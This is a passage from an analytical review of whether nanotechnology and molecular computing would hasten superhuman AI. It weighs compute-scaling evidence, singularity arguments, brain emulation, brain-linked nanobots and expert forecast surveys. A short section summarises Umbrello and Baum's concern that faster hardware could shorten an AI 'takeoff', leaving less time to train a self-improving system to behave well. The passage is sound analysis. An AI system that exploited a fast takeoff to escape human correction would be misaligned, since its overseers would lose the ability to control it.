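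There is now enough data to test this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated the computation that went into training each one from its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the number of tokens it learned from:

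training computation (FLOP) = 6 × parameters × tokens

They then compared this with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, while allowing for the model's release date and developer. Ten times as much computation multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right should therefore get 69 per cent right with ten times the computation, 83 per cent with a hundred times and 91 per cent with a thousand times.

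Computation mattered most for the best models. Between the first and last parts of the period, the training computation of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements in method that all developers shared contributed only a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to scale. Across all 809 models, computation explained only 32 per cent of the differences in performance, because many smaller developers got good or bad results for other reasons.

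This is the best evidence that hardware can improve quality as well as speed. A larger model trained on more text gives right answers to questions that the old model might keep getting wrong, however long it ran. But a test score is a narrow measure of quality, and the study compares models that companies chose to build, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Its data also end before the rapid gains of 2026, and the formula leaves out the computation a model uses while answering a question.

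By the same relationship, a company that used the efficiency of molecular computers to train with twenty times as much computation would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 2.8. A model scoring 80 per cent would then score about 92. That is a real improvement, but a twentyfold increase in computation at the frontier took well under a year in this period. Companies achieved that growth mainly by spending more money, and they can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate. Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if the growth of computation does. More efficient hardware would be much more valuable in that case.

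### Whether software is the real bottleneck

The commonest objection is that faster hardware is useless without the right program. The history of language models partly supports it.

Software clearly matters, since a laboratory with poor methods could waste all the computing power that APM might give it. Among the main developers in the study, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell about fiftyfold. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much computation to match one at the 90th.

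But better software may depend on better hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the measured progress in methods between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design that today's language models use. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more as computation grows, so a researcher with small computers would have benefited much less from them. The evidence relies partly on extrapolation, but if the finding is right, a large increase in computing power would make some existing methods work better without anyone inventing new ones.

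A machine might also write the missing software. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that this would follow from ordinary progress, because being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that people had made the improvements to their learning methods. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, admitted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that this was probably Walsh's strongest argument. He answered that a machine better than humans at everything would by definition be better at AI research too. That is true, but it assumes that somebody has already built such a machine.

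### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh also objected to the argument from speed. Borrowing an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he wrote that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on many other things, including years of experience and training, and a higher clock speed might not replace them.

Yampolskiy replied that nobody had tried the experiment. People have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play a decent game. He cited research on people who lack most of their brain tissue yet think almost normally, which suggests to him that brain structures are more general than they seem. He also compared the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran fast enough.

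Walsh has the stronger argument here. The 286 would succeed only if someone gave it a speech-recognition program, and the dispute is about whether the dog has anything equivalent. People with very little brain tissue still have human brains, so their cases are weak evidence about dogs. Yampolskiy also noted that IQ tests are timed, so extra speed would raise a person's score, but this shows only that the tests partly measure speed.

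The sped-up dog is a weaker objection to the argument from learning, because a developer with more computing power can train a bigger network instead of running the same one faster. That is more like breeding a different animal than speeding up a dog. Speed alone may never get a dog to play chess, but it helps a lot if the mind is already good. A sped-up mathematician could prove in an afternoon what would otherwise take years.

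In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, a talk on computation and molecular manufacturing, Minsky (1995) suggested that a difference in quality between minds might come from something as simple as memory. He guessed that the main difference between humans and chimpanzees is that humans have a larger short-term memory. A larger memory lets one part of the brain replay what another part did, so a person can notice which ways of thinking worked. He found it absurd that an animal with trillions of synapses can hold a seven-digit phone number in mind but has to write down a ten-digit one.

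If he was right, more hardware of the right kind could directly improve the quality of thought. But this was only a guess, and the size of working memory cannot be the only factor, because computers had far more of it than people long before they could reason well.

Minsky talked mostly about building things and gave no figure for how much computing power an intelligent machine would need. He liked Drexler's rods because they were "stuff that clearly could work", and because a designer who ran into trouble could always make the whole thing larger. Like Drexler, he worried about electrons leaking in electrical circuits, which would be faster. He also expected people to move their minds into roomier and more reliable "brains" one day.

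### Diminishing returns and hard limits

Another of Walsh's objections is that improvements get harder to find. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, its intelligence never quite doubles, however many generations there are:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... = ∞

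This is correct, but the harmonic series grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. We can't tell from the mathematics which series, if either, describes AI. The language models fall somewhere in between. Every tenfold increase in computation improved the odds by about the same factor, so each step took ten times as much computation as the last. Returns diminished steeply, but the best models kept improving because companies increased the computation even more steeply.

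Walsh also suggested that intelligence may have limits of its own. Primates with bigger brains live in bigger groups, which suggests that a person can keep up only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Perhaps other mental abilities have similar limits. He saw no reason to think that humans are either near such a limit or far below it. Yampolskiy thought that the limits might be too distant to matter, but he gave draughts as an example of a close one. Computers have solved the game completely, so extra intelligence cannot produce a better player.

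Some problems also grow too fast for hardware to keep up. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. Since 2^20 is about a million, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Walsh acknowledged that AI mostly avoids this with shortcuts that usually work, though he expected even those to fail on some problems.

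None of this rules out a machine that exceeds us. Walsh expected superhuman AI and argued only against a runaway increase in intelligence. To surpass people, a machine only needs to outperform them on problems that can feasibly be solved, and Yampolskiy was right that there are plenty of those.

### Waiting for experiments

A fast mind still has to wait for the world. A chemist who thinks a million times faster can plan the next experiment at once, but the reaction takes as long as before. If a share w of a project's time cannot be sped up, and a machine does the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

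overall gain = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If 1 per cent of a ten-year project is spent waiting, a thinker who is a million times faster does all the thinking in about five minutes and then waits 37 days. The project is finished about 100 times faster, and no further increase in thinking speed can improve on that.

| Share of time that cannot be sped up | Gain with a thinker 1,000 times faster | Gain with a thinker 1,000,000 times faster |
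|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 per cent | 909 | 9,901 |

If 1 per cent of the time is spent waiting, making the hardware a thousand times faster makes the work as a whole 91 times faster. A further thousandfold increase, where molecular hardware would be most useful, raises that only to 100 times.

Drexler anticipated the objection and argued that engineers need so many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, since tiny cracks depend on the details of how it was made. The behavior of products with every atom in place would be easier to calculate. Assemblers could also build small apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

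The methods in these replies would reduce the share of time spent waiting, but they all require working APM, so they can't speed up the research needed to develop it. Running experiments side by side also doesn't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, or speed up slow processes such as the ageing of an animal. The objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where there is little to wait for. AI has also advanced quickly in these fields.

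The same constraint applies to a well-known argument that faster machines would design still faster ones at an ever-increasing rate. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that machines with human abilities take over the research. They double their own speed in two years. Working twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite.

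Physics forbids infinite computing speed, and manufacturing time would limit growth much sooner. If each new generation of computers takes at least three months to build, speed cannot double faster than that, though it could still grow sixteenfold each year. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could shorten the building time, which may be its most important contribution to the argument.

Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, also warned against confusing this explosion in speed with an explosion in intelligence. If someone sped up an entire simulated society together with its surroundings, its members might notice no change. People outside would see them do everything faster, but that alone would not make them more intelligent.

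### What APM would do to the pace of AI

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, considered what this would mean for society. They were mainly concerned with "takeoff", in which an AI below the human level designs a better one, and so on, until the result far exceeds human intelligence. People can train the system to behave well during takeoff, but atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could shorten that period by making computers faster, leaving less time for the training.

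Umbrello and Baum cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a very fast takeoff was unlikely, but more likely if other technologies were already advanced when it began. He therefore wanted general AI to arrive early relative to nanotechnology. However, APM might make it easier to monitor groups doing dangerous AI research, though such surveillance has its own problems. Umbrello and Baum conclude that the net effect of APM on AI appears to be negative and potentially large.

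They also judged that a takeoff would depend heavily on software, making APM a relatively small factor. This second judgement fits the later evidence better, since language models have improved so much on printed chips. AI is also well ahead of APM so far, which is the order Goertzel preferred.

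## Copying or extending the brain with nanoscale tools

Whole brain emulation requires knowing how a brain's parts are arranged and how each one behaves, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, engineers would scan a brain, interpret the images as a list of neurons and connections, and run the result as a program. Nanoscale tools could sharpen the scan and label chosen molecules to make the images easier to interpret. They could also record the activity of living neurons, so that engineers would know how the simulated ones should behave.

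The plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail the brain's workings can be summarised instead of copied. They accept that without such a level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

### Slicing and imaging a brain

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200. Emulation therefore needs electron microscopes, which can image only the surface of a sample or a very thin slice. Sandberg and Bostrom preferred a Harvard prototype in which a diamond knife shaves a rotating block of preserved tissue into slices less than 50 nanometres thick. A tape collects the slices, so researchers can survey them at low resolution and return later to the areas of interest.

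The experts at their 2007 workshop wanted image elements of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. For a brain of 1.4 litres, that means:

1.4 × 10^-3 cubic metres ÷ (1.25 × 10^-24 cubic metres) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 elements

Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that nine-tenths of the brain could be imaged at lower resolution than the rest. A thousand microscopes, each with a thousand electron beams reading a million elements a second, would then image the whole brain in about three and a half years. Slicing it would take just as long with a thousand machines, each ten times faster than the prototype.

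They thought thousand-beam microscopes might be ready within ten years, because chipmakers were developing similar equipment to draw circuits with electrons. That was too hopeful; the Harvard and Google team that published a map of a piece of human cortex in 2024 used a microscope with 61 beams.

Electron microscope images show shape much better than chemistry. A synapse with a thick layer on its receiving side usually excites the next neuron, and one with a thin layer usually inhibits it, but the roadmap leaves open how well shape reveals a synapse's strength. Molecular labels could help. In array tomography, researchers stain thin slices with antibodies that carry glowing tags, photograph them, wash the stain off and repeat with another. Finally, they add metal and image the same slices in an electron microscope. Each antibody stain marks only one target or a small group of them, so a full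 chemical inventory would take a great many rounds.

APM would allow a more drastic scan. In 1994 Merkle proposed taking a brain apart atom by atom over three years, with a separate machine for each cube of tissue 0.4 micrometres wide. Each cube holds roughly six billion atoms, so each machine would have to remove and identify about 70 a second, far fewer than the million a second Drexler wanted from an assembler. But a whole brain would require about 2 × 10^16 machines. They would also have to recognise whatever they encountered, while an assembler handles only the parts it is given. Sandberg and Bostrom thought disassembly would probably need much more complex technology than assembly.

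### What researchers have mapped so far

A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system. Researchers finished the first one, for a worm a millimetre long, in 1986. The FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025. The best maps of mammalian brains cover about a cubic millimetre. The MICrONS project, a collaboration of American laboratories, published one from a mouse's visual cortex in April 2025.

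| Tissue | Published | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm | 1986 | 302 neurons | several thousand |
| Whole fruit fly brain | 2024 | 139,000 neurons | about 50 million |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | 57,000 | 150 million |
| Mouse cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | 200,000 | 523 million |
| Whole human brain | not mapped | 86 billion neurons | about 2.4 × 10^14 |

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the mouse sample would have to double about twenty times to match it. The mouse images take up about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 × 10^15 bytes). At that rate, imaging a human brain would produce 1.9 × 10^21 bytes. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) gives the capacity of all the Internet's data centres in 2018 as 1.45 × 10^21 bytes, which is less than the images would need. However, a computer could discard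 each batch of images after tracing the cells, so nobody would need to keep them all.

Tracing has improved more than anything else since 2008. Tracing the membranes in a cubic micrometre by hand then took one or two hours, so a cubic millimetre, which is a billion times larger, would have taken one person more than 100,000 years. Machine learning now does most of the tracing, although people still have to correct its mistakes and have thoroughly checked only a small share of the mouse cells. The biggest recent step towards emulation therefore came from AI, without help from APM.

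Simulations built on these maps are at an early stage. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into a working model, using the same simple equations for every neuron. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Tests on live flies largely confirmed these predictions, which is impressive for a model built mostly from a wiring diagram. But the model doesn't learn, and it doesn't simulate hunger, which makes sugar more attractive to a real fly at some times than at others.

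In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues announced a far larger simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They combined data from many mice, so it is not a copy of any one mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom's test for emulating an individual animal is whether someone who knew the animal would recognise the emulation, and neither model was built to pass such a test.

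### Whether a dead brain holds enough information

Slicing kills the tissue, so it records the brain's structure but not its activity. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this makes whole brain emulation unlikely without nanoscale neural probes, which would measure activity inside many living cells and synapses at once. Much of the brain's information processing happens within cells. Neurons use about 10 common chemical messengers and some 200 rarer ones, they influence neighbours through electric fields and drifting chemicals, and their branches perform their own computations. Existing tools measure either a few cells in detail or the whole brain coarsely.

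Some of Eth's evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that glial cells, which support neurons and sometimes affect their signals, outnumber neurons ten to one, but the counts Martins and colleagues use put the ratio near one to one. The worm is better evidence for his side. Its wiring diagram has been available for forty years, yet modellers still struggle to fully reproduce its behaviour, partly because the diagram omits the strength of each connection and the effects of the chemical messengers.

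Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to fill such gaps by repeatedly experimenting on neurons in dishes and improving their models. Eth replies that cells may behave differently outside the brain. His objection is reasonable, but the MICrONS team studied living tissue without the probes he had in mind. Before slicing the mouse's cortex, they used a microscope to observe about 75,000 of its neurons over many sessions while the animal watched films. The neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when a neuron fires. The protein is a few nanometres across, so it is a kind of nanoscale probe made by the cells themselves.

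Electrodes record faster signals from far fewer cells. A standard Neuropixels probe, widely used in animal research, reads 384 sites at once, and Neuralink's human implant has 1,024 electrodes. Giving every human neuron one electrode would take 84 million such implants. Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues (2013) discussed nanoscale recorders with wireless links in *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*, which includes an appendix by Eth on combining biology with nanotechnology. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) treat recording brain activity, mapping the brain and simulating it as separate fields.

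Jones made a more basic objection in a 2014 essay on mind uploading. He argued that biology computes with molecules, and that evolution, unlike a chip designer, had no reason to keep molecular details from affecting the levels above. If he is right, scale separation fails. A partial answer is that heat constantly jostles every molecule in the brain, so a thought cannot depend on exactly where each one is. Sandberg and Bostrom add that people have recovered their personalities after nearly drowning in cold water, when their brain activity had stopped, which suggests that lasting structure preserves most of what matters. But neither point shows that a model of the brain can leave out the amounts of various molecules in a synapse, most of which an electron microscope doesn't measure.

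Eth thinks probes could lead to human-level AI by making emulation possible, or by teaching engineers enough of the brain's principles to build a loose imitation. He considers the imitation more dangerous, because it would be as messy as a brain without necessarily having human compassion. He still favours developing probes, since an imitation might be possible without them and an emulation probably isn't, so they should help emulation more. His argument is plausible but hard to test, and AI companies have meanwhile made a lot of progress without copying brains. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of it in principle, but expected the first such computer to be a machine-learning system.

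### Kurzweil's robots in the brain

Kurzweil's better-known proposal is to extend the living brain. In a 2014 TED talk, he predicted that nanobots would "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". The neocortex is most of the brain's outer layer, and the synthetic one would run on remote computers. The nanobots would reach the brain through its capillaries, the finest blood vessels, which are so numerous that every neuron is within two or three cells of one.

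Martins and colleagues work the idea out in detail. They are advocates of it, since they include Freitas and an employee of Kurzweil's company. In their design, a robot of 10 cubic micrometres sits inside each neuron, where the axon begins and most spikes start. Another sits in each glial cell. A "synaptobot" of half a cubic micrometre monitors each synapse. Optical fibres with a total volume of 30 cubic centimetres collect the data, and transmitters in or on the skull send it to a supercomputer.

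One synaptobot for every synapse would take up about 121 cubic centimetres, and the fibres and larger robots would bring the total to about 153. That is 11 per cent of the brain's volume, slightly above the 10 per cent that Martins and colleagues treat as the safe limit. It is also about the volume of all the fluid that cushions the brain, and the skull cannot expand to make room. If each synaptobot monitored ten synapses, as Martins and colleagues also suggest, the total would fall to about 44 cubic centimetres.

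The data rate has a similar problem and a better solution. Martins and colleagues want to send 5.5 × 10^16 bits a second, which would fill about 345 transatlantic cables of the best kind they describe. But their figure assumes that each synapse receives about 18 spikes a second, ten times the average that Lennie found would already exceed the brain's energy supply. Most of it is also repetition, because a neuron sends the same spike to thousands of synapses. With a map of the connections, a computer would need to hear only from the neurons. At one spike per second and Martins and colleagues' 13 or so bits per spike, that is:

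86 × 10^9 neurons × 1 spike per second × 13 bits ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 bits per second

One such cable could carry this for more than a hundred people.

Heat makes the same choice more pressing. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through the brain each minute, carrying away roughly 48 watts for every degree the blood warms. Designers of brain implants usually try to keep warming below about a degree. Each synaptobot would have a computer capable of 100 million operations a second. Even at the efficiency of Drexler's rod logic, these computers would give off 1.4 megawatts if they all ran at once, so they could run only about a thirty-thousandth of the time.

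Sending the data also takes energy. Today's optical links use roughly a trillionth of a joule per bit. At that rate, the full stream would produce 55 kilowatts inside the head, and the stream from neurons alone would produce about one watt. If the robots burned sugar from the blood, fuel could run short before heat became dangerous, because a budget of 48 watts would use more than twice as much as the brain does. A system that monitors only neurons therefore looks compatible with physics, but the full design doesn't unless its parts are far more efficient than rod logic and today's optical links.

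### Getting in without causing harm

The robots would first have to leave the blood. The cells lining the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that about 98 per cent of small-molecule drugs cannot pass. Martins and colleagues mention gaps of up to half a micrometre, but their larger robots are more than two micrometres wide. They suggest imitating white blood cells, which are even wider and squeeze between the lining cells while the lining stays sealed around them. But white blood cells are soft and exchange chemical signals with the lining as they pass. A diamond robot would have to reproduce that exchange and could not change shape in the same way.

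Once inside, a synaptobot would crawl along axons at up to a micrometre a second, covering ten centimetres in a little over a day at top speed. Its size is a greater difficulty than its speed. A cube-shaped robot with a volume of half a cubic micrometre would be 0.79 micrometres wide, while axons in the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two halves, average 0.73 micrometres in diameter. Martins and colleagues expect only a small percentage of their robots to have trouble. A rod-shaped robot of the same volume, 0.4 micrometres thick, could enter more axons, but it would be four micrometres long and still too thick for the thinnest axons.

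Jones has also criticised medical nanorobots more directly, arguing that a machine with rigid, exactly fitting parts needs a clean interior, yet a robot in the body has to exchange fuel and signals with a fluid full of proteins that stick to surfaces. Freitas and his colleagues usually reply that diamond is chemically inert and that designers can tailor its surface. Martins and colleagues likewise expect that a properly designed robot would not provoke the brain's immune cells. This is a reasonable hope, but it has not been demonstrated, and proteins can still stick to inert materials.

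In the most encouraging experiment cited, researchers injected a flexible electronic mesh into brains through a needle and saw no sign of a chronic immune response for at least a year, while stiffer implants often cause scarring. However, one mesh in one place is much easier to tolerate than 2.4 × 10^14 synaptobots. If only one synaptobot in a million broke down, the brain would contain 240 million broken ones.

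### How each result would exceed a person

A perfect emulation would start with one person's abilities, and its hardware could only make it faster or run more copies. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about a thousand times faster than people. A detailed network of spiking neurons needs 10^19 FLOP/s, so a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could run about 95 such emulations at normal human speed. It could not run even one at that speed if the emulation had to include the chemistry inside cells.

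To raise the quality of thought, the owners would need other methods, such as scanning unusually able people, or experimenting on copies and keeping the changes that helped. Eth expects such changes to be much easier in software than in a living brain, but thinks a brain's architecture would limit how far they could go. Going beyond trial and error would also require a theory of intelligence, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

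An extended brain needs some of that theory from the start, because an outside computer has to interpret the brain's signals and respond to them. Experiments are still very far from doing this. In a 2018 system called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to turn a block. Sensors on their scalps picked up the decisions, and magnetic pulses delivered them to a third person's brain. Each decision was a single bit, and the groups averaged 81 per cent accuracy. Silva (2018), in *A New Frontier*, expects machine learning to help future nanoengineered interfaces adapt to the brain they serve, which might let the computer learn what the signals mean without anyone working it out first.

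Even a perfect link to a computer would not speed up a person's own neurons. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people make decisions and act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in vastly more. If that limit lies in the brain's central processing, a faster link would not remove it. Martins and colleagues imagine downloading knowledge almost instantly, but they concede that injecting facts might not produce understanding. The computer could instead do the understanding and give the person its conclusions. The pair might then outperform any human, but mostly because the computer could already do so alone.

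## When experts have expected it

Since the early 1990s, magazines, officials and researchers have asked experts to predict when molecular machines and machine intelligence will arrive. Most of the questions were about a component, such as a molecular motor, or a machine as intelligent as a person. Few were about a machine more intelligent than a person, and hardly any of the experts said such a machine would have to wait for nanotechnology.

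### Dates for molecular machines

In 1993 *Wired* magazine asked a hundred prominent people in high technology to name the field's wonders. Drexler's answer, recorded in Elon University's database of old predictions, was a forecast based on trends in miniaturisation. He expected that around 2015 devices would shrink to molecular dimensions and switching energy would fall to that of a molecular vibration. A million 1993 supercomputers would then fit in a pocket.

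Two years later *Wired* asked five researchers when there would be a nanocomputer. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall chose 2010 and Drexler chose 2017. Robert Birge, a chemist, and Donald Brenner, a materials scientist, both chose 2040, and Smalley chose 2100. The average is 2041, but it isn't very informative because the answers span ninety years. Drexler and Smalley chose dates 83 years apart, well before their public quarrel about assemblers.

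Engineers with less at stake were cautious about molecular computing in particular. In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a survey of Fellows of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. Christine, a blogger at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reported the results. The questions covered developments up to fifty years ahead. Judging by the percentages, about a hundred Fellows answered each question below.

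| Question | Likely | Equal chances | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will robust design tools for nanoscale fabrication become available? | 63.5% | 23.1% | 10.6% |
| Will nanoelectromechanical systems go commercial? | 57.7% | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| Will it be commercially viable to make nanostructured materials to exact specifications without machining? | 55.8% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| Will molecular self-assembly be commonly used to build integrated circuits? | 26% | 33.7% | 38.5% |

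Only the question about integrated circuits concerns building a computer from molecules, and it drew the most doubt. For each of the other three, more than three-quarters of those who gave a date expected success within twenty years. Christine found some answers too conservative, and wondered whether asking for dates had led the Fellows to consider the next twenty years instead of the next fifty. None of the questions was about atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The one on exact specifications comes closest, but a material can meet an exact specification without having every atom in place.

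*Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006) included a broader survey. William Bainbridge, of the US National Science Foundation, had consulted 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind. He asked them when each of 76 possible applications might be achieved. The median answer was 2040 for the mass production of "nanoscale molecular motors" for tasks such as manufacturing and medical treatment. It was 2050 for both molecular machines that would "solve a wide range of problems on a global scale" and robots that could perform surgery deep inside the body.

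Bainbridge wanted the dates as a convenient measure of how far away the contributors thought each goal was, and did not expect them to be accurate. The wording is also loose. Cells already mass-produce molecular motors, and people could disagree for years about whether a new drug made with them counts.

### Snodin's estimate and its parts

In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made a more explicit forecast of when what he called advanced nanotechnology would arrive. The term covers APM and any other nanoscale technology that can manufacture equally well. This requires much more than a molecular motor. The technology must make a wide range of high-performance products for about $1,000 a kilogram or less, and its machinery must produce its own weight in products at least every three days.

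Snodin guessed that such a technology has a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being feasible in principle, leaving aside the cost of developing it. If it is feasible, his median estimate for its arrival was 2110. He gave it a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and split this figure by whether "transformative AI" came first, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

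For the case where AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- a 40 per cent chance that, if both of these hold, someone develops it between the arrival of the AI and 2040

0.16 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.032, or about 3 per cent

He added 1 to 2 per cent for the case where nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI before it, for a total of 4 to 5 per cent.

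Snodin had a relevant doctorate and had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject, but he called his median date of 2110 "very made up". He thought the field had come perhaps 10 per cent of the way to APM in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90 per cent would take another 315 years, so his median assumes that progress speeds up a lot. He gave some reasons why it might, including better computer models of molecules, a well-funded private effort, and help from AI. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that something similar was 100 to 300 years away, or between 2113 and 2313.

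One reader thought even a 1 to 2 per cent chance by 2040 was astonishingly high, and put it below one in 10,000. He saw no research programme that could get there without several breakthroughs in a row, and no profit motive or arms race that would lead anyone to fund one. He also thought the lack of published rebuttals of Drexler meant little, because scientists who decide the idea is infeasible drop it, and publishing a refutation would do nothing for their careers. Snodin agreed that the field was not on track and accepted the point about careers, but he still took the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence for the idea. The reader's point weakens that evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone has a refutation.

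The gap between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent is large for someone deciding whether to fund research, but on either estimate, superhuman machine intelligence very probably won't come from APM in the next fifteen years.

### Dates for machines that equal people

Bainbridge's 26 contributors expected that in 2085 people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". This was the latest date for any of the 76 applications. They expected both molecular machines and a complete map of the brain's connections 35 years earlier, in 2050, so they apparently did not think the map would quickly lead to a working copy of the brain.

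Few of these people worked on AI, so although they may have known a good deal about nanotechnology, their views on AI were those of interested outsiders. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, a short summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds that the contributors to one of the reports were mostly experts from government, national laboratories, universities and companies. They included the director of a division of the National Science Foundation and someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

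Kurzweil's dates were much earlier. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the "singularity" in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He relied partly on nanotechnology, expecting three-dimensional molecular computing to take over once flat chips stopped improving. These dates are one man's extrapolations from trends in computing, so they are weaker evidence than a survey.

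*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results of a questionnaire given to participants at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. Thirty-five people replied, about 41 per cent of those present. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific creativity and social skills. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2150. The conference had attracted people who already took the subject seriously, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt".

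The best-known surveys are much larger. Since 2016 AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

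Other respondents in the same survey estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent probability.

| Survey taken | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

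AI Impacts ran the latest round of the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, explains how the organisers arrived at the sample. They emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. They then removed people they had invited by mistake.

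### Why the answers differ so much

In the latest round, the forecast dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every job are 56 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain a similar gap in their survey. They noted that people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may well have led them to give later dates. A forecast that shifts by half a century when the question is worded differently cannot be very precise.

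A smaller change in the question also affected the answers. In 2023, half of the respondents saw a probability, such as 50 per cent, and gave a year, while the others saw a year and gave a probability. For the question about tasks, the first method gave an even chance in 17 years and the second in 34.

The choice of respondents can bias survey results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents. People at these companies tend to expect faster change. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence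 Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have a career stake, and often a financial one, in rapid progress.

Bainbridge's contributors chose 2085, and AI researchers in 2024 chose 2042, partly because the contributors answered in 2005, long before language models, and mostly worked outside AI. They were also asked a different question. A machine "functionally equivalent" to a brain suggests one that does everything a brain does, while the later question requires only that machines do people's work.

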